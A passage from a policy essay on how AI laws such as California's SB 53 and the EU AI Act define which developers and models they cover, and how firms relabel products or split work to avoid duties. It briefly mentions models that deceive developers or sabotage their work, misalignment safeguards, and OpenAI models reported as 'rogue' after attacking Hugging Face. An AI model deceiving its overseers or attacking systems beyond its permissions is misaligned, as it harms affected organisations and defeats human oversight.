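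A definition based on past revenue can lag behind a fast-growing firm. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with no revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 will not be subject to them until January 2028, although it may release several frontier models before then.

### Compute, capability, use or company

Lawmakers can base duties on the compute used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, what people do with it, or the company that develops it.

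| Basis | What a firm must change to escape | What the regulator must know | Whom it catches by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train with less, or move work into activities that do not count | How the firm trained the model | Developers of large models that are harmless or out of date |
| Measured capability | Weaken the model, or test it less thoroughly | Which tests reveal dangerous abilities, and whether the firm ran them properly | Developers whose models do well in tests but are safe in practice |
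| Actual use | Stop the use, or describe it differently | What customers do with the product | Small businesses with routine uses |
| The company as a whole | Spend less, or divide the spending among companies that seem separate | The company's accounts, owners and partners | Large spenders whose models are well behind the frontier |

Compute is popular partly because officials can define, measure and verify it fairly easily, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET. It was especially useful while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track which companies were advancing by watching who bought scarce chips and energy.

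That advantage has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which did better in maths and coding than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. They add that a company can run hundreds of small models together, and the system may be dangerous even if no single model crosses the threshold.

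A capability test follows function most closely. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft would still have covered a developer that reached the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Legislators dropped this wording from the final bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, now wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a capability-based definition and keep it up to date.

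Developers usually run the tests themselves, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy gives this some support. The policy would have required the company to slow down if a model reached certain capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design it, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which takes the side of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies.

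Rules based on use place fewer demands on developers but can affect many other people. In early 2025 Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI made decisions that materially affected access to things such as jobs or loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected such a broad reading, but the business would have had to guess. Use is also a poor basis for regulating some frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users cannot be expected to notice.

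### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply frontier rules to companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. Because the threshold is based on spending, the clause would cover a laboratory that meets it before selling anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

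Their main argument is that many risks come from a company's practices rather than from any one model. A company might let a spy steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a powerful agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with a lot. The two could be dangerous together even if tests of each alone looked reassuring.

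Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a sound financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI model is more like the financial product, since its safety depends on continuing work against new attacks.

Company-level rules would also make several of the labels in earlier sections less useful. A covered developer would regularly report major new capabilities in all its models, including those still in training, so it would gain nothing by calling a model a preview, an internal tool or a minor update. To leave the category, it would have to cut its spending below $1 billion, which would make it hard to stay at the frontier.

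One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that with so few frontier developers, an attempt would be easy to notice. This is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for alliances between independent companies. A developer could also relabel its spending. If it spent $1.2 billion, it could book $300 million as customer support or chip design and report only $900 million. Tax authorities already argue with companies about what counts as research.

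A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. A developer with a budget of $200 million might reproduce last year's frontier model, and the clause would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no "very good answer" for risks from models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. This argument supports having company-level rules, but not relying on them alone.

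The proposal also replaces some disputes about definitions with others. Between regular reports, a developer would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a "substantial capability gain". This avoids the question of whether a model is new, but the developer would have to judge whether the gain was substantial.

SB 53, which became law a few months after Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, combines the two approaches. It covers companies that train a large enough model, but several of its duties concern the company's own conduct, including how it uses models internally. The paper had described this kind of mixture as a possible intermediate step.

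### When the company writes the definition

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, but each company chooses its own risk levels and what it will do at each one. The advocacy group ARI complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This describes SB 53 fairly well, though it is too strong for the EU, where providers of systemic-risk models must reduce those risks. Under SB 53, a Californian developer can change its legal duties by rewriting its framework, or by persuading officials that the words mean something else.

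OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public dispute of this kind. Released on 5 February 2026, it was the first OpenAI model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk levels. The Midas Project alleged that this label also required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and so had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

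OpenAI had written in the model's safety document, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but also that it lacked a robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

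Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was unambiguous. An analysis posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The word "probably" slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity, but the analysis still favours the Midas Project's reading.

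OpenAI labeled the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive proof that it was, so the company was not simply trying to choose the lightest label. Its position on the safeguards is weaker because it announced the narrower reading on the day it released the model, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. OpenAI was also interpreting a rule it had written, and its reading made the duty depend on its own judgment of an ability that only it was measuring, with tests it considered inadequate.

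California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has publicly decided who was right. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said those models clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards for them under its own reading. This does not settle the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the models in the attack were newer.

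Companies can also disagree with their critics about which document is binding. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said the older document was still the foundation of its approach and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

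Anthropic also wrote a separate document for SB 53, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. Some caution is understandable, since a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a promise in the legal document. But if companies include only the promises they consider safe to make, the fine doesn't apply to their other commitments.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A claim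 about misleading the public does not depend on which document is the official framework, so companies may find it harder to avoid through drafting. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as happens with American accounting rules. Gallagher attributes to Dean Ball the counterargument that the technology changes too quickly for officials to prescribe the best safety practices. A smaller reform would leave the writing to companies but have courts read any ambiguous promise in the stricter sense, unless the company clarified it before releasing the model. Courts often read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer because the insurer chose the words, and the same reasoning applies here. Companies would probably respond by promising less, so the law would also need to set a minimum.

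### Redrafting a clause

Suppose a state starts with this invented rule:

> A developer must publish a safety report on any model released to the public and trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer with a model well above the threshold could avoid the report by letting only its own staff use the model. The state could replace "released to the public" with wording that covers internal use:

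> ... any model trained with more than 10^26 operations that anyone, including the developer's staff, uses for a purpose other than testing it.

This also covers previews and releases to selected customers. It creates a dispute about what counts as testing, because a company whose engineers write all their code with the model could record the model's mistakes and call the work a test. The state could count a use as testing only if the company discards the output. But then a company that found and fixed a security flaw while testing the model on its own software would owe a report, because it used the output.

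The next gap is derivatives. The developer could use the covered model to train a smaller one and release only that. SB 1047 had a category for derivatives, which included copies that a developer had fine-tuned or combined with other software. But every item in the definition was some kind of copy, so a new model trained only on the original's answers would probably have escaped. The state could add:

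> The same duty applies to a model made by modifying a covered model, or by deliberately training on its outputs, if the new model keeps most of the covered model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons.

The ability test leaves out a tiny model that learned only to summarise e-mails. The word "deliberately" is necessary because the web is full of AI-written text, and almost any new model will learn from some of it. However, a developer that buys training data from a contractor could then say it did not know which model produced the data. Lawyers would also argue over "most", and somebody would have to test both models to compare their abilities.

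Affiliated companies could still divide the work. One subsidiary might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company add 3 × 10^25, with each claiming to have stayed below the threshold. SB 53 counts affiliates together when it measures revenue, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, and the state could do the same for training:

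> Work by companies under common control, or by companies carrying out a shared plan to develop a model, counts as the work of one developer.

The two subsidiaries would now together total 1.2 × 10^26. The new dispute is about what makes a plan shared. A cloud company that only rents out chips is a supplier, but one that also lends engineers and gets the first copy of the model looks like a partner. If courts read the phrase too broadly, a university that contributed a dataset could become jointly responsible for the report.

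Finally, the developer could publish one report and describe every later improvement as an update. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), but that still leaves room for argument. Google's own framework promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, though it had also done extra safety tests. Gallagher suspects that it was really a new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. The state could make that question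 irrelevant:

> The developer must publish a new report before any change that raises these abilities materially above the level in its last report, whatever it calls the change.

Comparing a model with the last reported version, rather than the previous one, prevents a company from avoiding a new report by dividing a large improvement into small ones. If 20 updates each raise a test score by 2%, the score ends up 49% higher. The developer and the state may still disagree about which tests to use. A company also should not have to wait for a week of testing before it closes a security hole. An exception for urgent repairs would solve this, but the company could then release an upgrade as a repair.

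These amendments still do not cover an independent company that trains an equally dangerous model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations. More careful wording about releases, partners and updates cannot fix that, because the threshold is based on compute. The state would have to add a test based on capability or on the company's spending.

### Broad definitions and legal certainty

Each amendment closes a gap by adding words such as "most", "shared" and "materially". Critics of broad definitions object that firms cannot know in advance what such words cover. For example, a lawyer might be unable to tell a start-up whether it would have to file a safety report if it trained a medical assistant partly on a covered model's answers. The start-up may drop the project even if a court would have found it exempt. Meyers and colleagues similarly worry that unclear duties in the EU AI Act could discourage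 companies from supplying components for high-risk systems.

Large developers can handle this uncertainty better because they already employ lawyers and safety staff, and some may benefit from a broader law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

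A precise definition also shows firms exactly how to avoid it. Lawmakers can keep the broad definition and restore some certainty with a safe harbour, a description of conduct that is definitely outside the rule. The state could exempt anyone who modifies a covered model with less than 10^23 operations and leaves its safeguards in place. The start-up could check this without a lawyer. Some firms would design their products to fit the exemption, so the state should set the limits so that even a model that barely qualifies is unlikely to be dangerous. A compute limit alone would not be enough, because a small amount of training on bad examples can greatly change a model's behaviour.

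Advance rulings suit harder cases. A firm describes its plan to the regulator, which replies in writing whether the law applies and must keep to its answer if the description was true. EU importers can already get a binding decision on the customs category of their goods. The decision normally lasts three years, and importers may not seek a better one for the same goods from a second customs office. OpenAI could have used such a procedure to ask whether its framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out that no independent body can currently settle such a question before a release.

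A ruling is less useful if the question behind it is incomplete, and the question put to New York's insurance regulator in 2000 left out covered credit default swaps. An AI ruling would therefore have to list the facts it relied on and expire when they changed, which might happen within weeks for a frontier model. Publishing the rulings, with trade secrets removed, would let smaller firms rely on them too.

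Regulators would also need enough experts to answer quickly. That is realistic for company-level rules that cover ten developers, but not for a clause on derivatives that could affect thousands of businesses. For those businesses a safe harbour is more useful, because they can apply it themselves.

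## Anti-avoidance clauses, designation and rules for overlapping laws

A firm may get around even a careful definition, and a legislature cannot amend its statute every time that happens. Some laws therefore let a court or regulator disregard the form a firm has chosen, or decide that a particular product belongs in the more strictly regulated category.

### Gregory v. Helvering and economic substance

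In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money, but if her company had handed them over to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after its creation. The second company did no other business. On paper this was a corporate reorganisation, so she reported only a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

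The US Supreme Court ruled against Gregory in 1935 even though she had followed every step in the statute. The Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it asked whether her transaction, apart from its tax motive, was "the thing which the statute intended", and found that no real reorganisation had taken place.

American courts built several tests on that ruling, as Borek, Frattarelli and Hart (2014) explain in *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* Under one test, courts treat a series of linked steps as a single transaction. In the earlier example, two companies each modify a model with slightly less compute than would make them its provider. If they had planned both steps together, a court applying this test could add up the compute. Another test is whether a deal has economic substance. Under the version Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, the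 deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

Courts have usually judged economic substance by comparing a deal's expected costs and benefits without the tax saving. The result can depend heavily on assumptions such as the discount rate. Suppose a restructuring costs $10 million and should bring in $1.5 million a year for ten years. That income is worth about $11 million today if the company discounts it at 6% a year, which makes the deal profitable, but only about $9.2 million at 10%, which makes it a loss. Each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert who supports the rate that helps its case.

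Borek and colleagues suggest also asking whether control has changed. A power station that buys the coal mine next door gains real control, because it can now order cleaner coal instead of negotiating for it. If a company has complete control both before and after a reorganisation, it could probably have had the same business benefits without one. Similarly, an AI developer might transfer a model to a new company that signs as its provider, but keep the power to retrain or withdraw it. Under the control test, the developer would still be in charge. Borek and colleagues don't regard the test as sufficient in every case. They are also not neutral, since all three worked for the US government in at least one of the two lawsuits they analyse.

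The main objection to these doctrines is that a firm can obey the words of a law and learn years later that it broke the law anyway. Congress made this risk more serious in 2010 by adding a penalty for deals that lack economic substance. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the tax return did not disclose the deal, and the taxpayer cannot avoid it by pleading good faith.

The objection has more force in AI regulation than in tax. A court can order a taxpayer to pay the tax it should have paid, but it cannot make a developer test a model before a release that has already happened. It can order tests now or impose a fine, and a fine requires clearer warning.

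EU law already makes roughly this distinction. In the 1980s the German company Emsland-Stärke collected export subsidies on potato products that it sent to Switzerland, only for them to come straight back. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm can lose an advantage if it artificially created the conditions for receiving it, did so in order to obtain it, and went against the purpose of the rules. In *Halifax*, a 2006 tax case, the court added that the firm must then repay what it gained, but that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. No court has applied this principle to the EU AI Act. It would probably help the European Commission move a product into its proper category, but give it less support for fining the company for its past classification.

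### Clauses that forbid avoidance

A written anti-avoidance clause gives firms more warning than an unwritten rule. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids a platform company to split a service, by contract, technology or any other means, in order to stay below the law's thresholds. The main thresholds for a service are 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The words "in order to" mean that the European Commission has to show that the company split the service for that purpose. A separate paragraph forbids companies that the Commission has already designated from doing anything that undermines their main duties, whatever the motive.

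The Commission does not appear to have based any published decision on the ban on splitting. The closest case came in 2023, when Apple argued that it ran five app stores and three Safari browsers, one for each type of device, and that only the iPhone versions were large enough to count. The Commission treated the app stores as one service and the browsers as another, because each did the same job on every device. Since it defined the services by function, it did not need the ban or have to consider Apple's motive. It would have been hard to prove that Apple had divided the services to escape a new law, because Apple had run separate versions for years.

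The American rules on swaps address labels more directly. In 2012 the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, adopted a rule that treats a contract as a swap if someone "willfully structured" it to evade the new swap regulations. A companion rule forbids doing business abroad for the same purpose. Under both rules, the form, label and paperwork of a deal are not decisive, and the CFTC considers whether the firm had a legitimate business reason.

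The regulator has to prove wilful evasion, which is difficult when a firm has lawyers and a plausible reason for its actions. The CFTC seems to have used the companion rule for the first time in 2023, eleven years after adopting it, against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It alleged that Binance had helped valuable American customers hide their location and trade through shell companies. Binance agreed to pay the CFTC $2.7 billion to settle this and other charges. Because the case concerned concealment, it is little guide to how the rule would work against a firm that openly relabels a product.

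The AI Act has no general clause of either kind. Its nearest equivalent is the power of national authorities to reclassify a system that a provider has wrongly treated as not high-risk. They need to show that the provider aimed to circumvent the rules only if they want to fine it for the misclassification itself. This is a better design than the swaps rule, because an honest misclassification leaves users just as exposed as a deliberate one. But the Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models. Under the recitals of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, the AI Office is also restricted, and may not use a more general power to get round the limits on its specific ones.

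California nearly adopted an anti-avoidance clause in SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill. The clause would have let courts disregard the separation between affiliated companies that had structured themselves to escape liability. SB 53 has no such provision and only adds affiliates' revenue together. New York's final law largely follows SB 53.

### Designating a model below the threshold

A regulator that can designate models can bring one under the rules without accusing anyone of avoidance. The distilled student model in an earlier example used 7 × 10^24 operations, below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If it was as capable as models above the threshold, the European Commission could still classify it as a systemic-risk model.

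The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's results in capability tests, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The Commission can also update these criteria.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 has no similar step for a model that is below the threshold but designated by the Commission, although EU law generally requires an authority to hear a company before deciding against it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after each refusal.

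The request must contain reasons that have arisen since the decision. The provider might show, for example, that much stronger models have since become common. If the provider thinks the original decision was wrong, it has to challenge it in the EU's General Court within about two months, and would normally have to comply while the case continues.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold by early December 2026. It must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, but its Article 52 page names none. Its enforcement guidance on the AI Act Service Desk describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as a first tool of choice and does not mention any designation. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Commission can withhold confidential information from the list. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August, but that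 decision concerned a service under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI had itself declared enough users to meet that Act's threshold. A decision about a model's capabilities would be much easier to dispute.

### How MetLife escaped designation

The insurer MetLife won such a dispute in the United States. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place a large financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial system. The council designated MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued.

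In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. The council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also assumed large losses for other firms without properly estimating them. Collyer also held that the council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018.

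The council lost because it had departed from its published method without explaining why and had ignored costs that the judge considered relevant. The ruling did not establish that MetLife was safe. The European Commission could make a similar mistake by saying that it would rely on capability tests and then designating a model mainly because it had many users. The provider would then have a good argument against the designation. The ruling on costs would apply less easily to the Commission because it rested on American administrative law.

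European courts have so far been more willing to uphold designations. In July 2024 the General Court rejected a challenge by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to its designation under the Digital Markets Act. But ByteDance had met that law's numerical thresholds, so it was presumed to be a gatekeeper and was trying to rebut that presumption. The Commission would have no such presumption to rely on when designating a model below the compute threshold.

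A company can also leave a category by changing its business. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, lost its designation in June 2016 after cutting its assets by more than half. Lawmakers should welcome this kind of exit, because the risk it posed shrank along with its duties.

### One health agent under four overlap rules

Two laws may apply to a product even when it is correctly classified. Lawmakers can settle the overlap in several ways, and their choice affects what a firm gains from changing its product's label.

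Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads patients' home blood pressure measurements and advises them when to change their drug dose. Medical device law requires the company to test the agent on 500 patients, and a separate AI law requires 800, including 200 over 75. These numbers are invented, but in the EU the agent's advice would make it both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. The company is considering removing the medical claims and selling the agent as a wellness coach, which neither law covers.

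| Overlap rule | Tests with the medical label | Tests if the wellness label succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter law applies | 800 patients, 200 of them over 75 | None |
| Device law displaces the AI law | 500 patients | None |
| Compliance with device law counts for both | 500 patients, if that protects patients equally well; otherwise more | None |
| A residual duty applies when no special law does | Whatever the special laws require | Enough to show that the agent is safe |

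Under EU device law, if several classification rules fit a device, the strictest decides its class, so a company cannot reduce its duties by adding a lower-risk description to a higher-risk one. When two different laws apply, it may be unclear which is stricter. One might require the company to keep an AI agent's logs so that officials can investigate errors, while another requires it to delete patients' data early. Neither law is stricter overall, so lawmakers have to say which takes priority.

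Industry groups wanted the second rule for medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* argues that device law is already rigorous, and that the AI Act's duties would add complexity and slow patients' access to new technology without raising standards. The European Parliament proposed a similar rule, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final 2026 compromise rejected it. Both laws will therefore apply to the agent from August 2028. Only a few devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk class.

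Lawmakers did choose displacement for machinery. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the Commission must write the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. If it copies them faithfully, manufacturers will have one law to follow and users will lose little, but if it weakens them, companies will have a reason to present products as machinery.

The third rule addresses much of the medical industry's complaint. If device law protects patients as well as the AI Act does, the company loses nothing by having to show it. The 2026 amendments let the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for products whose own laws give equivalent protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. But the Commission has to compare the laws requirement by requirement, which could take years. In the invented example, the Commission should reject the 500 tests unless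 device law protected older patients in some other way.

A similar rule already links the AI Act to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. This rule would not help the health agent, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. A security certificate also would not be evidence that the agent recommends the right dose.

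The first three rules do nothing once the company is outside both laws, and only a residual duty still applies to an agent classified as a wellness product. The EU has such a duty in the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific EU law covers the same risk. The AI Act's recitals describe the regulation as a safety net for products that are not high-risk. It is less certain how well the regulation fits software sold without a physical product, and it does not specify how many patients a company must test. A small company may find such a vague duty hard to plan for, and a regulator may enforce it only after someone is hurt.

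The third and fourth rules work best together. The company would run one test for both laws, and if it dropped the medical label, it would still have to show that the agent was safe. It would save less by relabelling, so the boundary between the two categories would matter less.

### Notices, records and shared files

None of these tools works if the regulator does not know that a firm has classified itself. The least burdensome remedy is to require a notice, such as the entry in the EU database that the AI Act requires even for exempt systems. The European Commission proposed abolishing this entry in 2025. According to *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025), it reasoned that registering exempt systems would be a disproportionate burden because they pose no significant risk. This assumes that every provider has classified its system correctly, which the register helps officials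 check.

An entry costs a provider little, but notices alone will not deter many firms. If an authority received 5,000 of them and examined 100 at random, each firm would have a 2% chance of being checked. In the earlier example of software for schools, relabelling was profitable whenever the chance of a penalty was below 17%. Officials would therefore have to use the notices to choose which firms to check, for instance by looking for "preparatory" tools whose advertisements promise to pick the best candidates.

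Records of the classification decision, such as the assessment that the provider of an exempt system must keep, contain more information. For general-purpose models, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to confirm which of their models the rules currently cover and to document why. For example, a model released before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

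Outsiders often cannot reconstruct such decisions. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that OpenAI had published a summary of the training data for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is built on Luna and does not differ enough to count as a separate model, it may not need its own summary. OpenAI could have made its position clear by publishing one sentence on how it had classified Sol, although that would not have shown whether the classification was correct.

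Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, proposes a broader measure, a public taxonomy that would show the choices behind a developer's safety claims without dictating them. These choices include what the developer counts as conclusive testing and when it stops testing. The taxonomy would make developers easier to compare, but it would take more work than a note on classification, and a developer could fill in the categories with stock phrases.

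Recording a decision takes little work for a firm that has already made it. The larger drawback is that lawyers may write the record for the regulator and leave out their real doubts. To encourage candour, lawmakers could follow American tax law and lower the penalty when a firm disclosed the questionable arrangement in advance. Some pressure to disclose seems necessary. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

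Shared files would expose firms that describe the same product differently to different authorities, as Blackstone did when it presented itself as a passive investor for tax and an active manager for securities law. The health agent's maker might tell a device regulator that the agent only encourages exercise, and tell a data protection authority that it needs patients' prescriptions to advise on doses. An authority that saw only one of these statements could find it reasonable.

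Even within the European Commission, the 2026 amendments let officials use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. This restriction protects trade secrets and stops a company's answer to a narrow question from becoming evidence in an unrelated case. Without it, companies might volunteer less information. But a company that has given contradictory descriptions under the two laws is the least likely to agree. A narrow exception to the consent requirement would let authorities share the category a company has claimed and its stated grounds, but not test results, source code or customers' data.
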